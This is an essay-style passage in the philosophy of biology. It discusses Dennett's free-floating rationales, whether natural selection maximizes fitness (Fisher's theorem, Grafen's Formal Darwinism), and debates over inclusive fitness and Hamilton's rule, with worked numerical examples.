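Dennett's reply depends on an ambiguity in the word "why", which can mean "how come?", asking for a cause, or "what for?", asking for a purpose. The pebbles on Dawkins's beach lie in bands because waves move large and small ones differently, but the bands have no purpose. The sieve does have one, because earlier sieves fed the larvae that built them, and this helps to explain why sieves exist now. Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, takes Dennett to mean that purposes appear once organisms start to reproduce and sustain their lineages. Organisms can then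 have reasons for what they do, even though most could never state or think of one.

A 2015 blog post, *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"*, accepts the underlying pattern but objects that free-floating rationales are redundant once we know which birds survived and why. A rationale is not another cause, but it can still be useful, just as a centre of gravity adds no mass to an asteroid but helps describe how it moves. A rationale picks out which of a trait's effects mattered, and so suggests what would happen if those effects changed. For example, if the sieve is for catching food, a larva whose mesh is too coarse to hold the available food should go hungry.

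Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, raises a more damaging objection to Mother Nature, which is that her supposed beliefs explain nothing. He agrees with Dennett that a purely physical description misses real patterns in selection. But the intentional stance explains actions by beliefs as well as desires. A person may carry an umbrella because they mistakenly believe it is going to rain, whereas natural selection has no beliefs that could be mistaken. The history of selection in the sea explains why sticklebacks newly arrived in a lake have armour. Dennett might answer that adaptations lag behind the environment, so the armour resembles an outdated belief about predators, but calling that history a belief adds nothing to the explanation.

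Millikan disagreed with Dennett for a different reason. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she says that he treats the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance, which always leaves some freedom in interpreting nature's purposes. On her theory, a trait gets its function from its history of selection, and no interpreter is needed. Dennett's view makes it easier to accept that there may be no single right answer about whether a frog's detector is for finding flies or dark moving things. Millikan's view better explains why a biologist can be wrong about what a trait is for, since the biologist can be wrong about the trait's history.

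The philosopher Jon Ringen put the objection as a dilemma. Either the mechanism of selection lets us do without purposes, or purposes are real and cannot be reduced to that mechanism. He said a truly purposive system would respond appropriately to new circumstances, and selection cannot guarantee this because it can only filter the variants that happen to arise. Dennett agreed about selection but replied that engineers can't guarantee it either, since some are brilliant and others adopt whatever solution happens to occur to them. He thought people and natural selection differ in how well they track reasons, but neither does so perfectly.

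Ringen discussed snails castrated by a parasite, and took optimality principles to predict that the snails would evolve the best response. Dennett disagreed, arguing that the snails might evolve that response, or they might die out and take the parasite with them, or the two might continue in a rough cycle. Free-floating rationales are therefore much better at explaining existing traits than at predicting which traits will appear. They are still testable, because an experiment today could refute a claim about what an existing sieve does for a larva.

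### Is the design real?

Dawkins holds that biology differs from physics because it studies complicated things that look designed. In a later passage that NetFuture quotes, he refers to a powerful "illusion of good design". Veit (2021) writes in *Agential thinking* that biologists such as Dawkins, when pressed, say their talk of agents is only metaphorical. Veit contrasts this with Dennett's 2017 claim that the living world is "utterly saturated with design, with purpose, with reasons".

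Dennett also thought that denying design could do harm. He described Harvard medical students who seriously underestimated the power of natural selection, and he blamed biologists for telling them so often that the design in nature was only apparent.

Much of this disagreement is about what "design" means. Both men thought that selection, without a mind or foresight, produced the eye by accumulating small improvements. They would agree that the eye has a design in the sense of an arrangement of parts that exists because it works well, but not in the sense of a plan that somebody had.

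There is a substantive disagreement about human purposes. Dennett held that our purposes derive from natural selection, much as a robot's derive from the people who built it, and that brains consist of parts that understand nothing. He thought that if the eye's design were unreal because no mind produced it, the reality of our own designs would be in doubt too, because our neurons have no minds. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg accepts something close to that conclusion. Veit reports that Rosenberg argues physics has ruled out purposes everywhere, including in human thought. Dawkins wanted to keep the ordinary contrast, writing that people design an airliner on drawing boards but that nobody designed our bodies that way.

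That contrast can hold even if Dennett is right that minds are made of mindless parts and differ from selection only in degree. A person designing a lobster trap can think of a bad entrance and reject it before building it, whereas selection can eliminate a bad sieve only after some larvae have built it and gone hungry.

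## Whether natural selection maximizes fitness

Biologists who calculate the best number of eggs for a bird to lay assume that selection has brought birds at least close to that number. Textbooks of behavioural ecology often state that natural selection maximizes fitness, but most population geneticists deny that it does so in general. Average fitness rose in the earlier example of a type with a 1% advantage, but those organisms copied themselves exactly, and each type's fitness did not depend on how common the other was. Many real populations meet neither condition.

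### Four claims about maximizing

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright compared evolution to climbing hills. Each point on his adaptive landscape represents a possible set of allele frequencies in a population, and its height is the population's mean fitness at those frequencies. In Wright's picture, selection moves the population uphill to the nearest peak. The population may stay there even if another peak is higher, because reaching that peak may require crossing a valley of lower fitness.

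The picture combines a claim about where populations stop with a claim about which way they move. These are separate, since a population could always move uphill and still stop halfway up a slope. Ecologists usually have another idea in mind, which is closer to economics: each organism behaves as if it were trying to maximize its own fitness. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, therefore distinguishes four claims:

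| | At equilibrium | As a direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises mean fitness |
| Fitness of individuals | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible phenotype that maximizes its own fitness | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

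In a companion article, *Fitness maximization*, Birch argues that none of these claims implies any of the others. Two simple models illustrate this.

### A peak where most individuals do badly

In regions with malaria, one copy of the sickle-cell allele helps to protect people against the disease, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. Call this allele S and the usual one A. Let fitness be the chance of surviving to adulthood, relative to people with one copy of each, and suppose that it has the following values:

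| Genotype | Fitness | Share of newborns at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.85 | 73.5% |
| AS | 1 | 24.5% |
| SS | 0.10 | 2.0% |

If S has frequency q and people mate at random, the average fitness of each allele's carriers is

A: 0.85(1 − q) + q

S: (1 − q) + 0.10q

S spreads when it is rare, because nearly all its copies are in AS people, and declines when it is common, because too many are in SS people. The A and S alleles have equal average fitness when 1.05q = 0.15, where q is the frequency of S, so S settles at a frequency of 14.3%.

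The population's mean fitness is 1 − 0.15(1 − q)² − 0.90q². It peaks at about 0.871 at the same frequency, so the population has reached the top of Wright's hill. Yet only 24.5% of newborns have the best phenotype. AS parents cannot reliably pass on their combination, because on average half the children of two AS parents are AA or SS.

Selection can even reduce the share of people with the best phenotype. If S starts at 50%, half of all newborns are AS, and mean fitness is 0.738. As selection brings S down to 14.3%, mean fitness rises to 0.871 and the share of AS newborns falls by more than half.

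### A valley where everyone does their best

The prisoner's dilemma gives the opposite result. Suppose that asexual organisms meet in random pairs, and that each inherits a tendency either to cooperate or to defect. Fitness is now the number of offspring. Two cooperators leave three each, and two defectors leave one each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves five and the cooperator none. If x is the fraction of cooperators, the averages are

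cooperators: 3x

defectors: 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

Defectors do better whatever x is, so they spread. But the population's mean fitness is 1 + 3x − x², which falls as x falls. If defectors start at 1%, they make up more than 99% of the population after 13 generations, and mean fitness has dropped from almost 3 to almost 1, its lowest possible value. Selection alone causes this decline.

Each individual nevertheless ends up making the best response to what the others are doing, because an organism that meets a defector leaves one offspring if it defects and none if it cooperates. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, therefore separates whether nature maximizes something from whether individuals do. In the sickle-cell model the population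 reaches a maximum but most individuals do not, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma only the individuals do.

Playing a best response maximizes fitness only in a modest sense, since every defector at the end leaves a third as many offspring as each original cooperator did. Selection also doesn't always lead to a state in which everyone plays a best response. Birch mentions populations that play rock-paper-scissors. For example, male side-blotched lizards come in three types, each of which can outcompete one of the others, so each type spreads and then gives way to the next.

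### Genes that work in combination

Wright's landscape does describe some models correctly. If fitness depends on one locus, mating is random, selection acts only through survival and each genotype has a fixed fitness, then mean fitness rises until it reaches a peak. The sickle-cell model meets all these conditions. The prisoner's dilemma violates the last condition, because a defector's fitness depends on how many cooperators are left.

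In 1964 P. A. P. Moran showed that fixed fitnesses are not enough when two loci are involved. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists three results that Moran proved:

- Mean fitness does not depend on allele frequencies alone.
- The points where a population stops changing are not, in general, peaks or other level points of mean fitness.
- Mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

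This can happen even in a haploid model simpler than Moran's. One locus has alleles A and a, and another, on a different chromosome, has B and b. Organisms with the matched combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, while those with the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. Suppose half the population is AB and half is ab, so mean fitness is 1. With random mating, half of all matings are between the two types, and half the offspring of those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation therefore has a fitness of 0.5, which lowers the mean to 0.875. The mean falls to 0.839 a generation later and settles at about 0.820, where selection removes mismatched organisms as fast as mating produces them.

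Every allele stays at 50%, so the population has not moved on Wright's map, but its mean fitness, the height on that map, has fallen. Selection favours parents with good combinations of genes, but mating breaks the combinations up. (If AB became slightly more common than ab, it would take over, and mean fitness would climb back to 1.) Moran concluded that adaptive landscapes of this kind do not exist in general.

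### Fisher's fundamental theorem

R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, seems to rule these cases out. He stated that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness can apparently never fall. Fisher compared the theorem with the second law of thermodynamics, but he also constructed an example in which mean fitness decreases.

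Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, explained that Fisher's position was consistent because the theorem concerns only part of the change in mean fitness. Ewens (1989), in *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, brought this reading into mainstream population genetics.

The partial change depends on each allele's average effect, which is roughly its contribution to fitness averaged over the genotypes in which it currently occurs. More exactly, the average effects β are the numbers that best predict each genotype's fitness when one adds up the values for its two alleles, with "best" meaning the smallest squared errors. If P is an allele's frequency, the population's mean fitness W̄ is 2ΣPβ, where Σ means the sum over alleles. With primes for the next generation's values,

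total change = 2Σ(P′β′ − Pβ)

partial change = 2Σ(P′ − P)β

The partial change is what would happen to mean fitness if allele frequencies changed but average effects did not. The theorem, for separate generations, is

partial change = σ²_A / W̄

where σ²_A is the additive genetic variance, the variance in fitness that the average effects account for.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. When half the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, so the mean is 2.25 and the genetic variance is 0.5625. (With one allele each, the factor of 2 disappears from the formulas.) The theorem therefore gives a partial change of

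0.5625 / 2.25 = +0.25

Selection reduces cooperators to a third of the next generation. If cooperators still averaged 1.5 and defectors 3, the mean would be 2.5, which is 0.25 higher than before. But both types now meet fewer cooperators, so their averages drop to 1 and 2.33. The new mean is 1.89, so the total change is −0.36.

Price interpreted Fisher's fundamental theorem to mean that selection improves a species' fitness for the conditions that existed an instant earlier. He thought actual mean fitness was about as likely to fall as to rise, and was disappointed that the theorem measured fitness by a standard that keeps changing. Researchers are still looking for a quantity that reliably does not decrease. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) proposes one for populations under weak selection.

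Fisher had a reason to care about the partial change. He measured fitness as a rate of growth, births minus deaths, and a species whose growth rate stayed far from zero would either die out or overrun the earth. The total change therefore has to hover around zero in the long run, and Fisher wanted to know what selection contributed to it. He gave a separate equation for the total:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

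Here M is mean fitness, W is the additive genetic variance, D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C is the effect of crowding, where C is a constant. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) derives a more detailed version with two further terms, a gain from selection that removes extreme variants and a loss from new mutations.

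### Does selection push mean fitness upward?

Grafen defends the partial change as a natural way to isolate the contribution of selection. If that is right, selection always pushes mean fitness upward, even when other causes lower it by more. Birch denies this, because the part of the change that Fisher left out can also be an effect of selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection favours defectors, and their spread lowers mean fitness. In Birch's view, selection pushes the population towards higher fitness but also changes the fitness landscape itself.

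Samir Okasha offered a defence in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2008), arguing that the partial change is the change that selection would produce in a constant environment. This requires counting the population's own genes as part of the environment, since average effects can change even when the climate, the predators and the fitness of every genotype stay the same. In the sickle-cell model, for example, S has a lower average effect when it is common, because it is more often paired with another S. Okasha argues that this broad usage makes sense when applied to a single allele, whose surroundings include the other allele at the locus. Fisher thought of the environment in much the same way.

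Birch replies that restricting the claim to constant environments makes it trivial. When an allele's effect depends on how common other alleles are, selection changes the environment by changing allele frequencies, so the environment cannot stay constant while selection acts. The revised claim is then only that selection raises mean fitness when there are no such interactions, which nobody disputed.

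Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, compares Fisher's method with isolating gravity from the other influences on a moving body. Frank sees no way to resolve the disagreement between people who find such separations misleading and those who find them useful. The comparison supports Fisher's calculation, because physicists treat gravity as a separate force even though a falling ball's speed creates the air resistance that slows it. But air resistance never makes a dropped ball rise, whereas the side effects of selection can more than cancel the partial change. Okasha's reading therefore makes sense of what Fisher calculated, but Birch is right that it gives no reason to expect mean fitness to increase.

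The theorem is an even weaker basis for claims about individuals. *The purpose of adaptation* presents it as the formal foundation for the view that organisms appear to have the purpose of maximizing their fitness. But at the sickle-cell equilibrium, three-quarters of newborns lack the best phenotype, and the theorem still gives no change. This is because both alleles have the same average effect, so the additive genetic variance is zero. Inferring what individual organisms do from allele frequencies requires a further argument.

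### The streetcar theory

In *Darwinian adaptation, population genetics and the streetcar theory of evolution*, Hammerstein (1996) used the geneticists' own models to argue that selection can lead to well-adapted individuals after all. In this theory, a population is like a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Genetic details determine the temporary stops, but new mutations can start the streetcar moving again. The population reaches the final stop when no mutation likely to arise in the long run could change its phenotypes.

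The sickle-cell equilibrium would end if a new allele, R, arose that protected against malaria and never caused anaemia, whichever allele it was paired with. Carriers of R would have a fitness of 1 in a population with a mean fitness of 0.871, so R's frequency would grow by nearly 15% per generation while it was rare. R would eventually replace both A and S, and everyone would have the best phenotype.

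Hammerstein showed that a final stop is a fitness maximum or, when fitness depends on what others do, a Nash equilibrium. This supports Birch's claim about individuals at equilibrium, if "stable" means stable in the long run. It does not support the corresponding claim about mean fitness, because the population of defectors is at a final stop if no mutation can produce a new strategy, and its mean fitness is as low as it can be.

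Whether a real population reaches its final stop is an empirical question. Mutation has to supply variants that remove the genetic obstacle, as R does, and some obstacles may be too hard to remove. Selection also has to favour the same phenotypes for long enough. If malaria disappeared before R arose, R would have no advantage over A, and S would decline even without R. Birch cites Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who expect a population that has recently colonized a new habitat to be near a short-term equilibrium, but not one that is stable in the long term. Because the streetcar theory depends on mutation, it does not show that selection alone would maximize anything.

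Ecologists can rarely check these conditions before they start, because they seldom know which genes underlie a behaviour. Instead they bet that the genetic details will not matter, which Grafen called the phenotypic gambit in 1984. Birch thinks this is a good way to generate hypotheses but not enough to establish them. If birds lay the number of eggs that a biologist calculates to be best, Birch would treat the match as a reason to investigate their past. A study of their genetics and mating system could show whether the conditions that let selection produce such a result held for these birds.

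## Grafen's formal argument that organisms act as if maximizing inclusive fitness

In 1999 Grafen set out to replace as much of the phenotypic gambit as he could with proof, in what he called the Formal Darwinism project. The project connects the equations for changing gene frequencies with the mathematics that economists use to find the best of several options. Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, gave the first proof, which covers organisms that do not affect one another. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, extended it to social behaviour, and Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, gave a shorter version for readers new to the subject.

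### Deriving the Price equation

The genetic side of the argument is the Price equation. Let pᵢ be the frequency of a gene within individual i, which is 0 or 1 in a haploid organism and can also be ½ in a diploid one. Let wᵢ be the individual's number of successful gametes, meaning the eggs or sperm that end up in offspring. The gene may be a little more or less common in those gametes than in the parent, so its frequency there is pᵢ + Δpᵢ. Its frequency in the next generation is then

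p′ = Σ(pᵢ + Δpᵢ)wᵢ / Σwᵢ

Subtracting the present average frequency, p̄, from both sides gives

p′ − p̄ = Σ(pᵢ − p̄ + Δpᵢ)wᵢ / Σwᵢ

Now multiply both sides by w̄, the average number of successful gametes. On the right, this turns the sums into averages over the population. The average of (pᵢ − p̄)wᵢ is the covariance of p and w, so

w̄(p′ − p̄) = Cov(pᵢ, wᵢ) + E(wᵢΔpᵢ)

where E is an average over individuals. Dividing by w̄ gives the version with relative fitness that appeared earlier.

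Suppose four asexual organisms have gene frequencies (p) of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and leave 3, 2, 1 and 2 exact copies of themselves (w). Five of the eight offspring carry the gene, so its frequency rises by 0.125, from 0.5 to 0.625. The equation gives the same increase. The average of the products of p and w is 5/4, and the product of their averages is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the covariance is 0.25. Dividing this by the average of two offspring gives 0.125, and the last term is zero because the copies are exact.

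The equation also holds for any weighted sum of gene frequencies, so it can track a trait that many genes affect. But it takes the numbers of offspring as given and leaves out what the organisms did to produce them.

### An optimization programme

An optimization programme consists of a set of feasible phenotypes and a maximand, the quantity to make as large as possible. For the bird that does best with four eggs, the feasible set is broods of three, four and five, the maximand is the number of surviving chicks, and the solution is four. The programme contains no genes, generations or other birds, and a biologist can write it down without claiming that any bird solves it.

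This is why Grafen thinks that population geneticists who proved that mean fitness can fall were answering a different question. A programme for mean fitness would have to search a population's possible genotype frequencies, not the phenotypes available to one bird.

To connect the two sides, Grafen assumes that an organism's genotype determines its phenotype, and that its phenotype determines its number of successful gametes, which is the quantity to be maximized in the simplest case. He then needs two further ideas.

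There is scope for selection if some possible gene, including one that no organism carries, would change in frequency. Suppose the four organisms had left 3, 1, 3 and 1 offspring. The actual gene would have stayed at 0.5, but an imaginary gene in the first and third organisms would have risen from 0.5 to 0.75, so there would still have been scope for selection.

There is potential for selection if some feasible phenotype would spread once an individual had it. If four organisms leave two offspring each, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential for selection if a feasible change would let one of them leave three. A gene for that change would rise from a quarter of the population to a third.

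### The four links

Grafen proved four connections between these ideas:

1. If every individual has an optimal phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
2. If all individuals fall short of the optimum by the same amount, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential for it.
3. If individuals attain different values of the maximand, there is scope for selection, and the expected change in every gene's frequency equals its covariance with the value attained.
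4. If there is neither scope nor potential for selection, every individual has an optimal phenotype.

The proof of link 1 starts by assuming that everyone has an optimal phenotype. Everyone then has the same number of successful gametes, because anyone with fewer would not be at the optimum. Nothing can covary with a number that is the same for everyone, so no gene, real or hypothetical, changes in frequency. No alternative phenotype would spread, because no feasible phenotype yields more successful gametes.

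Link 4 runs in the opposite direction. If some individuals had more successful gametes than others, an imaginary gene found only in the most successful individuals would spread. So if there is no scope for selection, all individuals must be equally successful. If there is also no potential for selection, no feasible phenotype would do better, so all individuals are at the optimum.

Grafen admits that these results look obvious to anyone who already thinks of selection as optimizing, but he wanted to derive them without assuming that it optimizes. They hold for any number of genes, however those genes interact. The quantity being maximized is also the same for every trait, so Grafen expects an animal's liver, kidneys and brain to work together as if they had a common goal.

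Genes that follow different rules of inheritance have different maximands. A man with one son and one daughter has two successful gametes for most of his genes. Grafen points out that the count is one for the genes on his X chromosome, one for those on his Y chromosome and none for those in his mitochondria, which only mothers pass on. Selection on these genes can therefore favor different traits. Most genes are on the other chromosomes, and Grafen expects those to prevail.

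### Good years and bad years

Real organisms face luck, and it is not obvious what they should maximize when the same phenotype does well in one year and badly in the next. Grafen lists the possible states of nature, each with a probability. A state covers everything left to chance, from the weather to which allele goes into which sperm. If inheritance is fair, the last term of the Price equation is then zero on average, and

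expected change in p̄ = Cov(pᵢ, E[wᵢ/w̄])

Here E is an average over the states of nature. The maximand becomes an individual's expected reproductive success relative to the population mean. The following example, with invented numbers, compares two rare types when good and bad years are equally likely:

| | Good year | Bad year | Average offspring | Average relative to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
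| Population mean | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Type B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

Type A leaves more offspring on average, but selection favours type B because an extra offspring in a bad year makes up a larger share of the next generation.

The argument also requires all individuals to face equivalent problems. Lightning may kill one animal and spare another, but each must have had the same chance of being struck. Otherwise individuals would have different optimization programmes to solve, and no single maximand would fit the whole population.

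### Hamilton's rule

Animals often affect how many offspring others have, especially their relatives. W. D. Hamilton published a rule for such cases in 1964. Selection favours a helpful act if

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's alleles. If an allele has a frequency of 20% in the population, 60% among helpers and 40% among those they help, then

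r = (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5

This is also the usual figure for full siblings in a diploid species that does not inbreed.

Suppose two sisters would have four offspring each, and either can give up one so that the other has three more. Helping satisfies Hamilton's rule, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. If a female carries a rare allele for helping, her sister has an even chance of carrying it too, so carriers average 4 − 1 + 1.5 = 4.5 offspring. Nearly everyone else has four, so the allele spreads.

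Yet a female has fewer offspring of her own if she helps. She has three instead of four if her sister does not help, and six instead of seven if her sister does. If selection led animals to maximize their own offspring, none would help. The Price equation is still correct, since carriers have more offspring on average. But they have more because their sisters help them, and a sister's behaviour is not among the phenotypes that a female could have herself.

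Hamilton's solution was to credit each individual with the effects it causes. Grafen begins with the offspring that each individual gains or loses through everyone's actions, and rearranges the sum by actor:

inclusive fitness effect = effect on own offspring + Σ(r × effect on another's offspring)

For helping, this is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5, which equals the difference between 4.5 and 4 offspring. The rearrangement leaves a remainder, and relatedness is the weight that makes that remainder zero or close to zero. When Grafen uses inclusive fitness as the maximand, again relative to the population mean, he can prove all four links for social behaviour.

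Biologists can also count the offspring an individual has with others' help, which they call its neighbour-modulated fitness. The review *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* notes that most researchers treat this method and inclusive fitness as equivalent for predicting how a population responds to selection. The advantage of inclusive fitness is that, in principle, it depends on what the individual itself does.

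### What the proof assumes

The 2006 argument rests on these main assumptions:

| Assumption | A case that violates it |
|---|---|
| No mutation | A parent passes on an allele that it did not inherit |
| Fair meiosis and no selection among gametes | An allele gets into more than half of a carrier's sperm |
| Equivalent problems | Some females are born small and can never lay as many eggs |
| No frequency dependence | A colour pattern protects its bearers only while it is rare |
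| Additive social effects | Two helpers at a nest achieve more than twice as much as one |
| Control by the actor | The value of a gift of food depends on the recipient's skill |
| Separate generations | Parents and their grown offspring breed in the same season |

Grafen describes a case in which counting offspring gives the wrong answer. In some social wasps, related females build nests together. Full sisters have a relatedness of 0.75, because their father is haploid and gives all his daughters the same genes. A female can raise two daughters of her own or help her sister to raise four instead of two. Counting daughters, she would give up 2 and gain 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so she should not help. But suppose that four daughters have a 60% chance of founding a nest together and two have only a 10% chance. The third and fourth daughters then add more to the chance of founding a nest than the first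 two do. Counting nests, she gives up 0.1 and gains 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so she should help.

Later work has loosened some of the restrictions. Grafen dealt with different classes of offspring, such as sons and daughters, in another 2006 paper. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* extends the Price equation to arbitrary classes and fluctuating populations, but does not prove results about maximization. For frequency dependence, Birch describes a suggestion by Andy Gardner and John Welch to treat the population's current mix of phenotypes as part of the environment. A phenotype can then be optimal in one generation but not in the next, which is probably unavoidable.

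The proofs of the links still leave out mutation. Grafen expects a realistically low mutation rate to make little difference. That is reasonable for one generation, but in Hammerstein's streetcar theory, new mutations eventually free a population from a genetic obstacle.

### Optimal for one generation

The most awkward case for Grafen's project is a population whose members are all optimal but whose offspring are not. Birch, adapting Grafen's examples, imagines that genotype AB produces the best phenotype and that AA and BB produce worse ones. At first every individual is AB and therefore optimal, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection, as link 1 requires. After random mating, the next generation is 25% AA, 50% AB and 25% BB, so half of its members are not optimal.

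The links are all true here, since they concern gene frequencies and A and B are both still at 50%. But the population was not at a stable equilibrium. If AA individuals have a fitness of 0.8 and BB individuals 0.5, relative to 1 for AB, A rises to 54.5% in the following generation.

The sickle-cell equilibrium, by contrast, is stable even though there is both scope and potential for selection, since a gene that gave everyone malaria resistance without anaemia would spread. Birch concludes that the absence of scope and potential is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium. Grafen has proved that everyone is optimal when scope and potential are both absent, but a population need not reach that state or remain in it.

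Grafen had described cases of both kinds himself. He replies that selection builds design by changing gene frequencies, whereas mating only reshuffles the genes into new combinations. This explains why he ignores the reshuffling, but an ecologist who studies the next generation will still find that half the animals have the wrong phenotype. Birch quotes Grafen's later admission that such cases may "call into question the meaning and value of the links".

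### Does the proof justify the gambit?

Ecologists assume that feasible phenotypes are varied enough to include good ones, and that genetics will not prevent the best from taking over. *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* (Okasha and Paternotte 2014) objects that Grafen's links between selection and optimality support neither assumption. The feasible set can be any size. If birds could lay only three eggs or five, laying five would count as optimal. The links would also hold in a world where genetic obstacles were everywhere and hardly any organism was well adapted.

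Birch makes a similar objection about change over time. Under Link 3, genes spread when they covary with fitness, but this holds both when improvements accumulate and when a population cycles through the same states, as the side-blotched lizards do.

Grafen called cases in which fitness is not maximized exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte ask how he knows this, since genes often interact. The success of ecologists' predictions might show that such cases are rare, but then that success, rather than the links, would justify the gambit. They also think that counting imaginary genes is a slightly devious way to connect selection with optimality. Without those genes, the sickle-cell equilibrium would be a counterexample to link 3, because people differ in fitness at that equilibrium but no actual gene changes in frequency.

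Grafen had already conceded that the results do not show when to expect a population of optimal individuals, and that showing this would take further assumptions about how populations change. In his 2014 reply to commentators, he admitted to some overselling but rejected every charge of serious technical error.

Okasha and Paternotte suggest a better use for the links, as axioms that any measure of fitness must satisfy. If two quantities both satisfy link 3, they must have the same covariance with every possible gene, so they can differ only by a constant. The links therefore almost completely determine what fitness is. This result doesn't seem to me to provide a defence of ecology, but it is a real achievement because biologists have found fitness so hard to define.

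### When social effects do not add up

Lehmann and Rousset pressed hardest on the social version of the argument. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, accept the result for organisms that do not affect one another, but think that additive effects are the exception in social life. One of their models concerns self-sacrifice. Each individual sacrifices itself with probability z, and its neighbour does so with probability zₙ. The individual's expected number of offspring is proportional to

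(1 − z)(1 + azₙ)

where a is the benefit of having a neighbour that sacrifices itself. The effects multiply because a dead animal gains nothing from its neighbour's sacrifice.

With a relatedness of 0.5 and a = 4, the stable value of z is 1/6. At that point the marginal cost of sacrifice equals half its marginal benefit, as Hamilton's rule requires. It is possible to write down a quantity that is largest at this value, namely

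(1 − z) × √(1 + 4z)

When costs and benefits don't simply add up, the quantity maximized is neither the individual's number of offspring nor the sum of its effects on itself and its relatives. Lehmann and Rousset conclude that calling the animal a maximizer in such cases is formally correct but not very illuminating. If costs and benefits did simply add up, the quantity maximized would be the benefit times relatedness, minus the cost, which is easy to interpret.

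Lehmann and Rousset also question how Grafen tests for potential for selection. He changes one individual's behaviour and asks whether a gene marking that individual would spread. But if a female alone carries the gene, helping her sister does not spread it. In Hamilton's reasoning, relatives who share the gene change their behaviour too. Lehmann and Rousset add that relatedness depends on who carries which genes, which Grafen's equations do not predict for the next generation. Grafen considers it a strength to need so little genetic information, because it makes the results general and because Darwin did not know how inheritance worked either. This is a fair answer for organisms living separately, but it is less convincing when the missing information affects the quantity being maximized.

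His later replies put less weight on exact proof. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that a fully general proof faces technical difficulties and argue that social biology would be nearly impossible without inclusive fitness. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, re-examine models in which other researchers had failed to find inclusive fitness maximization, and find it by reinterpreting Hamilton's definition and assuming that organisms mix phenotypes probabilistically. Such assumptions can help because, if a new behaviour is rare enough, two relatives seldom perform it at the same time, so its effects are nearly additive.

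In 2019, Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions proposed changing the definition of inclusive fitness instead. Hamilton's definition leaves out any offspring that an individual has because others helped it. Fromhage and Jennions would count those offspring, and argued that organisms should then appear to maximize inclusive fitness under much broader conditions. When effects are additive, the change doesn't affect which behavior maximizes inclusive fitness, because an individual receives the same help whatever it does.

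It can matter when effects are not additive. Imagine a bird that would raise one chick alone but raises three with a helper. By dying to drive off a predator, she would save four of her sister's chicks, which count as two of her own after weighting by relatedness. If we leave out the two chicks she owes to her helper, she appears to lose only one by dying and the sacrifice looks worthwhile, but she actually loses all three. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* defends the established concept against Fromhage's criticisms. One possible defence in this example is that the bird's own act deprives her of all three chicks, so all three belong in the cost. Hamilton's definition then gives the right answer, but only if biologists are careful about which effects they attribute to whom.

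### How general is Hamilton's rule?

The dispute over inclusive fitness became heated in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson questioned its value in *Nature*. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, recalls that 137 biologists signed one of the replies. Much of the disagreement about Hamilton's rule is about how to measure b and c. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, compares two methods. The rule can fail under the counterfactual method, which measures what would change if an individual acted differently, but not under the regression method, which fits a straight line to the numbers of offspring in the population.

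Suppose, for example, that helping costs an animal two offspring and gives its partner three, and that each gains two more if both help. Relatedness is 0.25. For an animal whose partner does not help, rb is 0.75 and c is 2, so the rule implies that helping should never spread. But if p is the frequency of helpers, the average difference between helpers and others is

−2 + (0.25 × 3) + 2(0.25 + 0.75p) = 1.5p − 0.75

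Helping therefore spreads once more than half the population helps.

The regression method gets this right by producing different costs and benefits at different frequencies. When 20% of animals help, the fitted cost is 1.36 and the fitted benefit is 3.64, so rb is 0.91, which is less than the cost. When 80% help, the cost is 0.64 and the benefit is 4.36, so rb is 1.09 and the rule is satisfied. The act itself is the same at both frequencies, but the regression includes the bonus for helping together in its estimates of b and c, so they no longer describe what a single act of helping does.

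van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, adds terms for such interactions, like the last term in the formula above. van Veelen sees no reason to insist on a rule with only a cost and a benefit, since a model can have as many further terms as the case requires. The University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025) presents this as the end of the debate, with many paths to cooperation and an explanation that depends on the details of each. That may be optimistic about the debate, but the mathematical point is hard to dispute. It also limits Grafen's project, because a rule whose terms vary from case to case does not provide one maximand for every organism.

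### What "as if" means

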